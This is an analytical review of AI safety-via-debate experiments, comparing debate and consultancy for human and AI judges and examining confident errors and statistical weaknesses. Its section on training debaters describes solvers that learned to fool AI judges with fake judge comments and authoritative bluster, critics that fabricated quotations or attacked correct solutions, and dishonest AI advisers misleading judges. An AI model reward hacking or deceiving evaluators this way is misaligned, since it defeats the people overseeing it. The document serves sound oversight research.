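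A judge who moves from 50% to 99% confidence in an answer gains about 1 bit if it is right and loses about 5.6 bits if it is wrong, so one such error cancels almost six equally confident successes. Judges gained an average of 0.09 bits per round in human debate and 0.01 in human consultancy, or about 0.24 bits per debate and 0.04 per consultancy when multiplied by the average number of rounds.

Judges in human consultancy were right 74% of the time but gained almost nothing on average, which could only happen if they were confident in many of their mistakes. If every judge started at 50% and right verdicts carried 90% confidence, wrong verdicts would typically have carried about 90% confidence in consultancy and 93% in debate to produce the reported averages. These are geometric averages, which a few errors at 99% would pull up. If right verdicts carried 80% confidence instead, the figures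 would be about 85% and 88%.

On this estimate, judges under both protocols were about as confident when wrong as when right. If so, debate reduced confident errors mainly by reducing errors overall, not by making mistaken judges less confident. The estimate is a weak substitute for a count of confident errors because it relies on rounded averages and an assumed confidence for right verdicts.

Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) made the experiment's data public in *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"*. The researchers' software recorded the judge's final probabilities in each session, so it should be possible to count the confident errors from the files. The archive's description gives no figures for them. A chart in the paper colours every verdict by the probability that the judge gave to the right answer, but it does not show counts by confidence level.

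The transcripts printed in the paper are too few to show how often judges are confidently wrong. In one of five randomly chosen human debates, the judge was wrong at 90% confidence. In five randomly chosen human consultancies, all the judges were right, at between 89% and 99% confidence, but all five consultants happened to be honest, and dishonest consultants cause most of the errors in consultancy.

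### Weaknesses of the comparison

The main result is statistically fragile. The reported percentages correspond to 24 errors in 154 human debates and 25 in 96 human consultancies. A 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about 0 to 21 points. If one more consultancy judge had chosen the right answer, the p-value would have risen to about 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

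The researchers also did not randomly assign sessions to the four conditions over the course of the experiment. They collected debates from February to August 2023, but developed consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 to their software in July. Participants came and went during those months. When consultancy began, the judges had more general practice, which should have helped them, but much less experience with consultancy than with debate, which should have hurt them. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

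Judges differed widely in skill, so a change in who was judging could have greatly affected the results. The best two judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them, and the better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time. If the strongest judges took more debates than consultancies, debate would look better than it is. Michael and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between judges, both in general skill and in skill at each protocol. Debate still had an advantage, but it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.0487). The model's estimates correspond to an accuracy of about 86% in human debate and 75% in human consultancy for a typical judge.

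This model does not adjust for who argued, which questions came up or when the session took place. The main test also treats all sessions as independent, although some shared a story or even a question. If some stories were much easier than others, verdicts on the same story would vary less than verdicts overall. The researchers checked for this and found little sign of it, so an uneven mix of stories is less likely to have produced the result.

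The participants were unusual too. Six of the 19 belonged to the research team and so knew what the experiment was meant to test. Judges inevitably knew whether they were in a debate or a consultancy. All of them had also served as persuaders, and they discussed past mistakes in regular feedback sessions. Ordinary people without this practice might do worse under both protocols, and the experiment doesn't show under which one their performance would drop more.

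The judges began with almost no opinion about the answers, so the experiment also leaves out people who arrive with a firm belief and interpret the arguments to fit it. Rahman and colleagues later studied judges like this.

Dishonest debaters may also have failed to find their best strategies or given up too easily. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that this could have raised judges' accuracy in debate, and that it is hard to check from transcripts, because someone would have to invent a better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it. AI systems trained to win across many thousands of debates would search for such strategies much more thoroughly than the students, who were paid by the hour.

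The experiment cannot separate the value of rebuttal from the value of hearing both sides, because it had no condition with only opening statements. Some judges stopped after the opening statements, but they chose which debates to end early, so comparing those debates with longer ones would not show what rebuttal adds. NYU researchers later used AI debaters and an AI judge to test hearing both sides without rebuttal, which they called double consultancy. *NYU Debate Training Update* reports that double consultancy was as accurate as debate, but each debater made only one speech, so the debates had no rebuttal either. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debate was slightly more accurate than double consultancy on hard questions (65.7% against 62.0%) and almost the same on easy ones (82.5% against 82.2%).

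## Experiments with language models as the persuaders

When GPT-4 did the arguing in the NYU experiments, judges did no better in debate than in consultancy, and GPT-4 argued poorly in both. Khan and colleagues gave the same kind of questions to language models they had set up to argue more persuasively, and their human judges did clearly better in debate. They ran the experiments with human judges between November 2023 and January 2024, mainly using GPT-4-Turbo, so the results come from models that are now about three years old.

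### Accuracy of the human judges

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through Pareto, a company that supplies workers for labelling data, and kept the 21 who tended to agree with one another and explained their verdicts well. They deliberately did not use the answer key in making this selection. The judges then practised for five weeks on seven batches of questions while the researchers adjusted the models, prompts and word limits. In the main test, each judge answered 47 questions over four weeks without learning whether their verdicts were right. Together they made 953 judgments.

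Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Debate's advantage was statistically significant both in the static version (p = 0.001) and in the version where judges could ask questions (p = 0.048). Accuracy in debate was the same in both versions, which surprised Khan and colleagues because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about.

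With no adviser, judges were right 60% of the time. This figure comes from a separate set of 24 questions, because nobody could judge the same question twice, so the 28-point gain from hearing a debate is approximate.

The 953 judgments cover only 47 questions, so they are weaker evidence than 953 unrelated judgments would be. The practice batches help to make up for this. In every batch, judges were right in 86% to 92% of static debates, and debate beat consultancy whenever a batch included both. In the early batches, debate might have won because its transcripts were longer. Khan and colleagues then gave consultants 300 words per turn and each debater 150, and debate still beat consultancy.

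Debate was ahead even in the first batch, which used GPT-4 without selecting its best arguments. The NYU experiment could easily have missed an advantage of the size that Khan and colleagues found, so its different result for GPT-4 does not necessarily conflict with theirs. With only 163 sessions, its 95% confidence interval for the difference between the protocols runs from about 15 points in favour of consultancy to 10 points in favour of debate.

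### Confidence of the human judges

Judges were underconfident in debates, and their Brier scores were better there than in consultancies. On average, they were slightly more confident in debates than in consultancies, so the lower error rate in debates did not come from judges becoming more hesitant. Khan and colleagues found that debate remained more accurate when they excluded judgments below any given confidence threshold.

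Some of the underconfidence comes from the confidence scale, which stopped at 95%. A judge who felt certain and was always right would still look underconfident by 5 percentage points. The cap also hides how sure the mistaken judges were, because 95% could mean slight doubt or complete certainty. At NYU, where judges could report higher confidence, they were overconfident in every condition when they reported more than 90%.

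Individual judges differed much more in consultancy than in debate, both in accuracy and in Brier score. Nearly all of this extra variation came from sessions with dishonest consultants, whom some judges detected far more often than others did. Relying on a single judge is therefore riskier in consultancy than in debate, unless that judge is known to be good at detecting dishonesty.

Combining several judges' verdicts also helped. Khan and colleagues added up different judges' confidence in each answer and chose the answer with the higher total. This raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%, and it improved consultancy too. Other judges of the same question therefore did not share most of the mistakes made in debate. However, these debaters had not trained against the judges, so they had no chance to learn tricks that work on most people.

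### Making the models more persuasive

Khan and colleagues used two methods to improve the models' arguments without using the answer key. One was best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N drafts of its next argument. Another model, without access to the story, compares each draft with a stock reply in which the opponent merely asserts that its own answer is better, and estimates how likely it would be to side with the draft. The draft with the highest estimate goes into the transcript. In the main human test, N was 16 for both debaters and consultants.

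The other method is critique and revision. A critic that has read the story suggests several ways to improve an argument, another model picks the most helpful suggestion, and the debater rewrites the argument. This made models more persuasive than they were without help, but less persuasive than choosing among drafts did. It also led some dishonest debaters to concede, because the critic asked for evidence that the story did not contain.

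To measure persuasiveness, the researchers held a tournament between 20 debaters, made from four language models with different amounts of selection and revision of their arguments. GPT-4-Turbo judged the matches. Each debater received an Elo rating, as chess players do, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Every pair of debaters argued both sides of each question, so a high rating meant that a debater was persuasive whether its assigned answer was right or wrong.

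When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, it was right in 76% of debates and 54% of consultancies. It scored 48% with no adviser and 92.5% when it could read the story. Its accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as consultants became more persuasive.

Results under the two protocols diverged because selection helped different sides. It helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that training had already made the models good at defending true answers, which left more room to improve their lies. In debate, every model was more persuasive when defending the truth, and this advantage was larger for higher-rated models.

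The more persuasive debaters in this tournament also quoted more of the story and invented fewer quotations, which makes the rise in accuracy less surprising. Accuracy might not rise in the same way in a domain without quotations to check. The AI judge was much more accurate when it was given only the quotations than when it was given quotations with arguments, which suggests that the arguments mostly helped the dishonest side. It was most accurate after one or two rounds, so the third round did not help it.

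Unlike the human judges, the AI judges were also overconfident under both protocols, especially in consultancy. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, yet remained more than 98% confident each time.

**Results with human judges.** Human judges saw far fewer kinds of debater than AI judges did. Khan and colleagues had them judge 519 sessions with two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, for comparison with GPT-4-Turbo. Like AI judges, they were less accurate after debates between the weaker models. The weaker models were also less persuasive as consultants, so the consultant's honesty made less difference to the judges' accuracy.

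This supports the claim that better debaters help human judges, but the experiments being compared used different models and different questions. GPT-4-Turbo may simply have understood the stories better. The two weaker models produced almost the same results with human judges, although their Elo ratings were 139 points apart. Khan and colleagues infer that different things persuade people and AI judges. If so, a rating from an AI judge doesn't reliably predict how often a model would fool a person.

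### Coding questions for people who cannot program

In the story experiments, the debaters' only advantage is having read the text. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt to give them an advantage in expertise instead. Researchers at NYU asked people with no programming experience to judge questions about computer programs. The judge saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function would produce. Nothing was hidden from the judge, who could also search the web.

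Five people who had worked on the experiments by Khan and colleagues took part in two small pilots. In each pilot, every judge did two debates and two consultancies. The first pilot used fairly easy problems and the second used harder ones.

| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| Right verdicts in debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Right verdicts in consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
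| Average probability given to the right answer in debate | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| The same, with an honest consultant | 84% | 65.6% |
| The same, with a dishonest consultant | 80% | 87.5% |

Judges reached 19 right verdicts with consultancy and 16 with debate over both pilots, but a difference of three could easily be due to chance. The complete failure of the dishonest consultants is more informative. The averages imply that five sessions in the first pilot and two in the second had a dishonest consultant, and that judges favoured the right answer in all seven. In the second pilot, judges were more confident in the right answer when the consultant was lying than when it was honest.

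The excerpts from the judges' explanations show why. One function counted the sentences beginning with the word "I" in the text "Hello world", so the right answer was 0. The dishonest consultant argued for 1 by appealing to the function's abstract and metaphorical logic, and the judge took this vagueness as a sign that the consultant had no real argument. Other advisers contradicted themselves between turns or conceded that their answer was implausible.

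Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates concerned the same function. It looks like a standard routine for writing a number in another base, so 22 is a plausible answer for 8 in base 3. But this version subtracts where the standard one divides, so it returns 222. In these debates, the honest debater's explanation did not lead to the right verdict.

The researchers do not count the pilots as evidence against debate. They wanted to study situations where AI systems can exploit people who know less, and the judges' success in consultancy showed that these models could not. Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, so the researchers removed those hints. It still often refused or switched sides on easy questions. It argued more willingly for wrong answers on hard questions, but the honest debaters also made many more mistakes on those.

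The researchers dropped the project in this form. They concluded that such experiments need models trained to deceive well, or at least models not trained against deception. The judges also hardly used the search box, and when they did, some searched for the name of a variable from the function, which meant nothing outside it. This would matter more with a model that lied better, because it could invent a consistent but false account of how the programming language works, and the judge would need outside information to discover the lie.

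### Persuasion by more recent models

Current models are much better persuaders than those in these experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group who chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

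| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and researched them for about eight hours. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI system and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, AI also persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity than canvassers from a fundraising firm did.

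Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead mainly to the amount of information it can supply. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the average number of checkable factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to about 12.

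Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and predicted it better than the number of accurate claims did. This is a correlation between group averages, so it does not prove that each extra claim persuades people. The limit on the AI also changed both the length and the speed of its messages, so their effects are hard to separate.

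The findings on false claims are more worrying for confident error. People whose partner made a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was associated just as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. If judges in consultancy react the same way, a detailed false case could raise their confidence without raising their suspicion.

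However, changing someone's opinion about a policy is different from deceiving them about a fact. A policy proposal has no answer key, and accurate new information may give someone good reason to change their mind. The AI systems could usually argue for a policy without defending a false statement, whereas a dishonest consultant has to defend one particular wrong answer, sometimes against clear evidence in the text. A 13-point shift on an agreement scale also cannot be converted into a percentage of people who would choose a wrong answer.

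The listeners' situation also differed. Judges in consultancy know that the adviser may be lying, and in the story experiments they can trust the wording of quotations. The people in the persuasion study had no such warning, and nobody argued the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues showed how persuasive a single current model can be, but they did not test what happens when an equally capable model replies.

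These results still give a reason to expect more confident errors in consultancy than the 2023 and 2024 experiments found. In the invented example from the theory, a dishonest consultant convinced the judge 60% of the time, causing 30 confident errors per 100 sessions. If a stronger model raised that rate to 80%, there would be 40 errors. In debate, the effect of a stronger model depends on whether the honest side's rebuttals improve as much as the dishonest side's arguments.

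Word limits restrict how many claims a dishonest debater can make, which should remove part of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found. But an honest debater with the same limit may not have room to answer a dozen false claims, since explaining why a claim is wrong usually takes more words than making it. The good calibration that Khan and colleagues found also may not hold when debaters manipulate their judges. In the detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues, even the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

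### Training debaters against an AI judge

Choosing the best of 16 drafts puts only mild pressure on a model to exploit its judge. Reinforcement learning puts much more pressure on it, because each reward changes the model, which can then discover tricks it would almost never have tried at first. Two 2026 studies trained models this way on mathematics problems, using AI judges because training requires far more verdicts than people could provide.

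In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve problems similar to those in a competition for strong school students. A weaker model judged whether each answer was correct, and the solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour. In the debate version, the researchers also trained the same model to act as a critic, rewarding it when the judge rejected the solution. They had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

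Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It wrote in an authoritative tone, declared some problems flawed, and added fake comments from the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained these fake comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

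With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept matching the answer key for much longer. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed near its peak instead of falling. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%. The critic's two-point gain is small, and the analysis overstated its certainty by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The sustained accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because people without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

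This success depended on limiting critics to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic learned to write very long objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless the rules restrain them. Even with a word limit, the critic fabricated quotations and bluffed about errors when the researchers deliberately weakened the judge.

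Wells and colleagues (2026) got a more mixed result in a similar experiment. Their solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack correct solutions in harsh, emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected those solutions. In a version with four turns, the critic first agreed that the solution seemed right, then condemned it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The solver probably kept improving because a correct solution was still its best chance of a reward, even though the judge was often wrong.

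The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the results. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the model used by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of its easier problems before training, so it had less mathematics to learn. They also set much tighter word limits for their own critics and used a more capable model as the judge. Wells and colleagues showed their main results for a single training run, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

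Someone training a better solver may tolerate a judge who makes more mistakes as long as the solutions improve, but those mistakes are a failure for anyone who relies on the judge's verdict. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic was the opponent meant to protect the judge from error, but it caused the judge to reject the truth. A human judge who trusts every confident objection could make the same mistake.

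The DeepMind study also found that recognising the truth was easier than getting a judge to accept it. The researchers used the answer key to train a critic in two separate ways. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic to learn from, or that the judge was too reluctant to change its mind.

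In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested five pairs of models on code and logic problems, without training them. The results suggest when an opponent helps an AI judge. Debate beat consultancy in the three pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote. Debate made no difference in the other two pairs, where the judges checked far less of the work once a critic had commented on it.

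None of these studies measured how often a person would be confidently wrong. The eight verdicts in the DeepMind study show how consistent the judge was, not how confident it was in each verdict. Its judge and debaters were also closely related models, while people have different weaknesses and can become suspicious of a repeated trick. The training studies do show that a debater under enough pressure will look for a judge's weaknesses, and that an opponent can exploit them too. Only experiments with people can show how often this would work on them, especially since Carro and colleagues found that debate helped human judges correct themselves but did not help weaker AI models.

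## Experiments with judges who already hold a belief

Judges in the story experiments had almost no opinion about the answer before anyone argued. People who check an AI system's claims about vaccines or climate change usually already have one, and a false belief makes it harder for a true argument to persuade them. Under the invented success rates from the earlier Bayes' rule calculations, a convincing case from an honest consultant favours the truth by only 1.5 to 1, so a judge who starts out 80% sure of the wrong answer should still be 73% sure of it afterwards. If only the true case survives a debate with working rebuttals, it favours the truth by 36 to 1, and the same judge should end up 90% sure of the right answer.

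Rahman and colleagues' judges, who assessed claims about COVID-19, probably held stronger beliefs than Carro and colleagues' judges, who assessed unfamiliar technologies.

### Claims about COVID-19 and the climate

Rahman and colleagues selected 68 judges from a survey of 650 people in the United States. Half held mainstream scientific views on COVID-19, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Each judge received claims related to their own survey answers, such as the claim that "stealth" transmission plays only a minor role in spreading the virus.

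The judge called the claim true or false and rated their confidence. After three rounds of argument, each followed by a written comment from the judge, the judge answered again. The advisers could cite web pages, and the researchers gave them real misinformation to cite when defending false claims. The researchers also told the advisers that winning mattered more than honesty.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
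|---|---|---|
| Judges | 51 | 68 |
| Sessions | 448 | 448 |
| Mainstream judges right before | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| Mainstream judges right after | 71.1% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges right after | about 69% | about 64% |
| All judges right after | 70.1% | about 60% |
| Brier score before (lower is better) | 0.272 | 0.266 |
| Brier score after | 0.231 | 0.335 |

(The approximate figures follow from the group sizes and the reported differences between the protocols.)

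Mainstream judges started with nearly the same accuracy under both protocols. Debate raised it by about 7 percentage points and consultancy lowered it by about 7, leaving a gap of 15 points. In these judges' 232 debates, about 16 more switches went from wrong to right than from right to wrong, while in their 227 consultancies, about 17 more went from right to wrong. Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate reduced harmful belief reversals, meaning switches from a right answer to a wrong one.

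Sceptics were only 4.7 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. With about 220 sessions under each protocol, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The study also doesn't establish that sceptics benefit less from debate than other people do, because the difference between the two groups was not significant in a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual judges (p = 0.13).

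How the researchers chose the debate judges is a bigger problem. They ran the consultancies first and then invited back 51 of the 68 judges, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful on average and had already practised on several consultancies. The mainstream judges among them didn't know more at the start, since their initial accuracy was almost the same as in the consultancies. But careful people may learn more from any set of arguments, so some of debate's 10-point lead could come from the selection. Comparing the same 51 people under both protocols would remove the effect of selection, though not the effect of practice.

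After consultancy, judges were right about 60% of the time, but their Brier score was 0.335, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always reporting 50%. Rahman and colleagues found that these judges were clearly overconfident when they gave high ratings. After debate, the score was 0.231, slightly better than 0.25.

These scores give a rough estimate of how confident the mistaken judges were. If judges rated their confidence in every right verdict at 80, their ratings for wrong verdicts would typically have been about 88 in consultancy and 82 in debate. If they rated every right verdict at 90, the figures would be about 91 and 87. On this estimate, judges in debate made fewer mistakes and were also a little less sure of them. The estimate assumes that judges were equally confident in their right verdicts under both protocols. It also treats the ratings as probabilities, although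 some judges may have used a low rating to mean they were guessing.

The final version of the study added human judgments of climate claims, and debate led consultancy by 4 to 10 points across COVID-19 and climate. The lead on COVID-19 was about 10 points, so the lead on climate was presumably closer to 4.

### Unfamiliar technologies

Carro and colleagues wrote questions about ten scientific and technical developments, including nuclear fusion, mirror molecules and exascale computers. Each topic has a true and a false general statement, such as that people have or have not built aircraft that fly faster than sound. Each topic also has ten narrower questions with two possible answers, one of which fits the false statement. For example, a judge who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably believe that the United States only funded research into them in the 1970s. The right answer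 is that it banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market.

Participants first chose between the general statements, which sorted them into those with a true belief and those with a false one. They then answered one narrower question and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After three rounds of debate or consultancy, in which each adviser could use at most 100 words per turn, they answered the same question again. Each person took part in only one session, so they had no practice, unlike the judges in the earlier experiments. The researchers recruited participants online, asked them not to look anything up, and excluded those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly.

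The advisers had to argue from the general statement that matched their side, which led to some bold lies. In a debate about supersonic flight, the honest debater described Concorde's passenger service and the American ban. The dishonest debater replied that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". A judge who has just read about Concorde has an obvious reason to reject this. In consultancy, a judge with a dishonest adviser would have had to think of Concorde without help.

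Carro and colleagues also had 232 more people read debates, answer again, and then discuss the question with other people or with AI models. Their answers before the discussion provide two more tests of the same debates.

| | Consultancy | Debate | Debate, before discussion with people | Debate, before discussion with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 80 | 92 | 127 | 105 |
| Right before | 51.3% | 41.3% | 52.0% | 50.5% |
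| Right after | 48.8% | 57.6% | 63.0% | 54.3% |
| Initially right, switched to wrong | 18 of 41 | 4 of 38 | 7 of 66 | 14 of 53 |
| Initially wrong, switched to right | 16 of 39 | 19 of 54 | 21 of 61 | 18 of 52 |
| Mean confidence before | 57.4 | 58.2 | 56.3 | 63.5 |
| Mean confidence after | 73.4 | 67.9 | 65.8 | 71.1 |

### Whether debate was more accurate than consultancy

Carro and colleagues report as their main result that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. Accuracy in the main debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant change after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028), while the small fall in consultancy was not significant (p = 1.0). But these tests compare each group with its own earlier answers. The two changes may not differ significantly from each other, and the paper reports no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges.

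A simple test on the final accuracies, 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy, gives a p-value of about 0.25. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 in favour of debate. But final accuracy may understate debate's effect, because the debate group started 10 points lower. Comparing the changes in accuracy gives a difference of 19 points and a p-value of about 0.03, before any correction for multiple tests.

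The comparison of changes has the opposite problem, because a group that starts at 41% has more room to improve. If its judges had become unsure and guessed, their accuracy would have risen to 50%, which is more than half of the observed gain. The low starting point came mostly from the people with false general beliefs. Only 20% of those in the main debate group began with the right answer, compared with 37.5% of those in consultancy.

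Pooling the three debate groups largely solves this problem. Together, their 324 judges started at 48.5% accuracy, close to the consultancy group's 51.3%, and ended at 58.6%. Compared with the consultancy group, they finished about 10 points more accurate (p about 0.11) and improved by about 13 points more (p about 0.10). Debate was probably more accurate, by roughly the margin found in the earlier experiments with human judges, but 80 consultancies were too few for this study to establish that on its own.

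The groups may also have differed in other ways. Carro and colleagues ran the protocols as separate surveys and describe random assignment to questions, but not to protocols. Average pay was £11.48 an hour in consultancy and £16.93 in the main debate group, which could have affected who signed up and how carefully they read. But consultancy judges could question their adviser, while debate judges only read a transcript. That difference should have helped consultancy, if it had any effect.

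Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. Of these, 58.4% were right, almost the same as in the main group, and Carro and colleagues say this suggests the benefit carried over. But 58.4% was not significantly better than chance. The confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the benefit could have largely disappeared on the new question.

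### Which judges changed their minds

Judges' switches between answers are clearer evidence than their final accuracies. Of all the judges in consultancy, 22.5% switched from a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 4.35% in the main debate group. More judges in consultancy began with a right answer, so it is fairer to compare only the judges who did. Of these, 44% switched to a wrong answer in consultancy and 11% in the main debate group. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in a thousand experiments. The difference also holds in the pooled groups, where 25 of the 157 judges who began with a right answer (16%) switched to a wrong one.

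Debate did not correct more mistakes than consultancy. Of the judges who began with a wrong answer, 41% switched to the right one in consultancy, compared with 35% in both the main debate group and the pooled groups. Debate's advantage over consultancy came from judges keeping answers that were already right, although the paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, emphasises correction.

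Judges in consultancy switched answers at almost the same rate whether their first answer was right or wrong, as they would if they adopted whatever the consultant argued. If the consultant opposed the judge's first answer in about half of the sessions, and no judge abandoned an answer the consultant supported, then 34 of the roughly 40 judges whose consultant disagreed with them switched, or about 85%. Nearly all judges would then have ended up agreeing with a consultant who was right half the time, which fits their final accuracy of 49%.

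If this estimate is right, Claude Opus 4.5 deceived a far larger share of its judges than the human consultants in Michael and colleagues' New York University study, who succeeded 40% of the time. But the judges' situations differed too much to attribute the whole difference to the model. The New York University judges had practised for months, knew how dishonest consultants worked, and could demand verified quotations. The judges in the newer study met a fluent expert once, on a subject they knew little about, and could not check anything. Carro and colleagues do not report separate results for honest and dishonest consultants, so their paper does not show directly how often the lies worked.

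Prior beliefs still mattered after a debate. In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people who started with a false general belief, so most of them still gave the wrong answer. Among people who started with a true one, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was significant on its own after correction.

This does not necessarily contradict Rahman and colleagues' finding that debate benefited mainstream judges more than sceptics, because their figures compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy. By that measure, debate's advantage in the study by Carro and colleagues was about 12 points for people with a true belief and 10 points for people with a false one.

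### Why mean confidence is not a rate of confident error

In consultancy, mean confidence rose by 16 points while accuracy fell slightly. In the three debate groups, confidence rose by 8 to 10 points while accuracy improved. Carro and colleagues suggest that the rise in consultancy reflects overconfidence rather than better judgment. This interpretation is reasonable, but we cannot tell from the averages how many judges were confidently wrong.

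Two groups with the same average confidence can have very different numbers of confident errors, meaning errors made at a confidence of 90 or above. If everyone in one group reports a confidence of 73, that group has no confident errors, however often its members are wrong. In another group, half the judges report 96 and half report 50, so the average is also 73. If half of the judges who report 96 are wrong, this group has 25 confident errors per 100 judgments.

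The published averages also mix right and wrong judges. Since 41 of the 80 consultancy judges ended up wrong, the rate of confident error could be anywhere from 0 to 51 per 100 sessions in consultancy, and from 0 to 42 in the main debate group. These ranges are too wide to rank the protocols. Carro and colleagues found that judges with high confidence after a debate were right more often than the rest, but they do not report the same analysis for consultancy.

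Judging by the averages, many of the mistaken judges in consultancy probably also became more confident. If only the 39 judges who ended up right had become more confident, they would have had to gain 33 points each on average to account for the average increase, which would take a typical judge from about 57 to about 90. In the main debate group, the 53 judges who ended up right would have had to gain only 17 points each, so it is more plausible there that the mistaken judges gained little or no confidence.

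In consultancy, more than four in ten judges changed their answer, about half of them to a wrong one, yet the judges as a group ended up much more confident. If they had kept their original answers, the rise in confidence might have meant only that they had thought about the question for longer. But a judge who has just learned that a well-informed adviser disagrees with them, and who cannot check which of them is right, has little reason to be surer than before.

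In the main debate group, the mean confidence of people who started with false beliefs rose from 61 to 70, even though most of them were still wrong after the debate. People who started with true beliefs ended at 66, so the group that was wrong more often was slightly more confident, as it had been before the debate.

A pure guess belongs near 0 on this confidence scale, so subtracting accuracy from mean confidence would not properly measure overconfidence. Changes within each group are easier to interpret, provided people use the scale the same way before and after the session.

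Some of the answers may also be disputable. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements from sources such as NASA but did not have experts check them. One of the "true" general statements is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, which is true or false depending on what counts as an organ. A few bad questions would affect both protocols, so they would distort the absolute number of errors more than the comparison between protocols.

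### Panels of human judges

Accuracy improved more after debate when judges' answers were combined. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people into 72 artificial groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority answer was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it (p = 0.028), a gain of 19.4 percentage points. The same people improved by 13 points as individuals.

Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave the highest accuracy in the study, 65.3%, up from 45.8% before the debate. But it beat simple majority voting by only 2 groups out of 72, and with either method, 14 more groups were correct after the debate than before. This is very weak evidence that confidence adds useful information to a vote. The researchers did not form groups from the consultancy judges, so the results also don't show whether voting would reduce the errors caused by a lone consultant.

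The panel's accuracy depended heavily on its members' initial beliefs. After the debate, simple voting was right in 83.3% of the groups where most members began with a true general belief, and in 41.7% of the others. A vote can correct one mistaken member, but usually not two who share a false belief.

Talking to other judges was less useful than voting. In one condition, two to four people discussed the question online for 3 to 10 minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their mean confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. In another, each person talked with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a nonsignificant change, and confidence rose from 71.1 to 76.1. Discussion therefore raised confidence without reliably improving accuracy, even after people had heard both sides. Agreement within the group may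 have reassured judges much as an unopposed consultant would.

### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Both studies repeated their experiments with AI judges and got different results. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas copied from their participants, including their age, politics and answers to the COVID-19 survey. These judges were right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. People were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona 69.8%. Debate beat consultancy with every kind of AI judge, by 19 points with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

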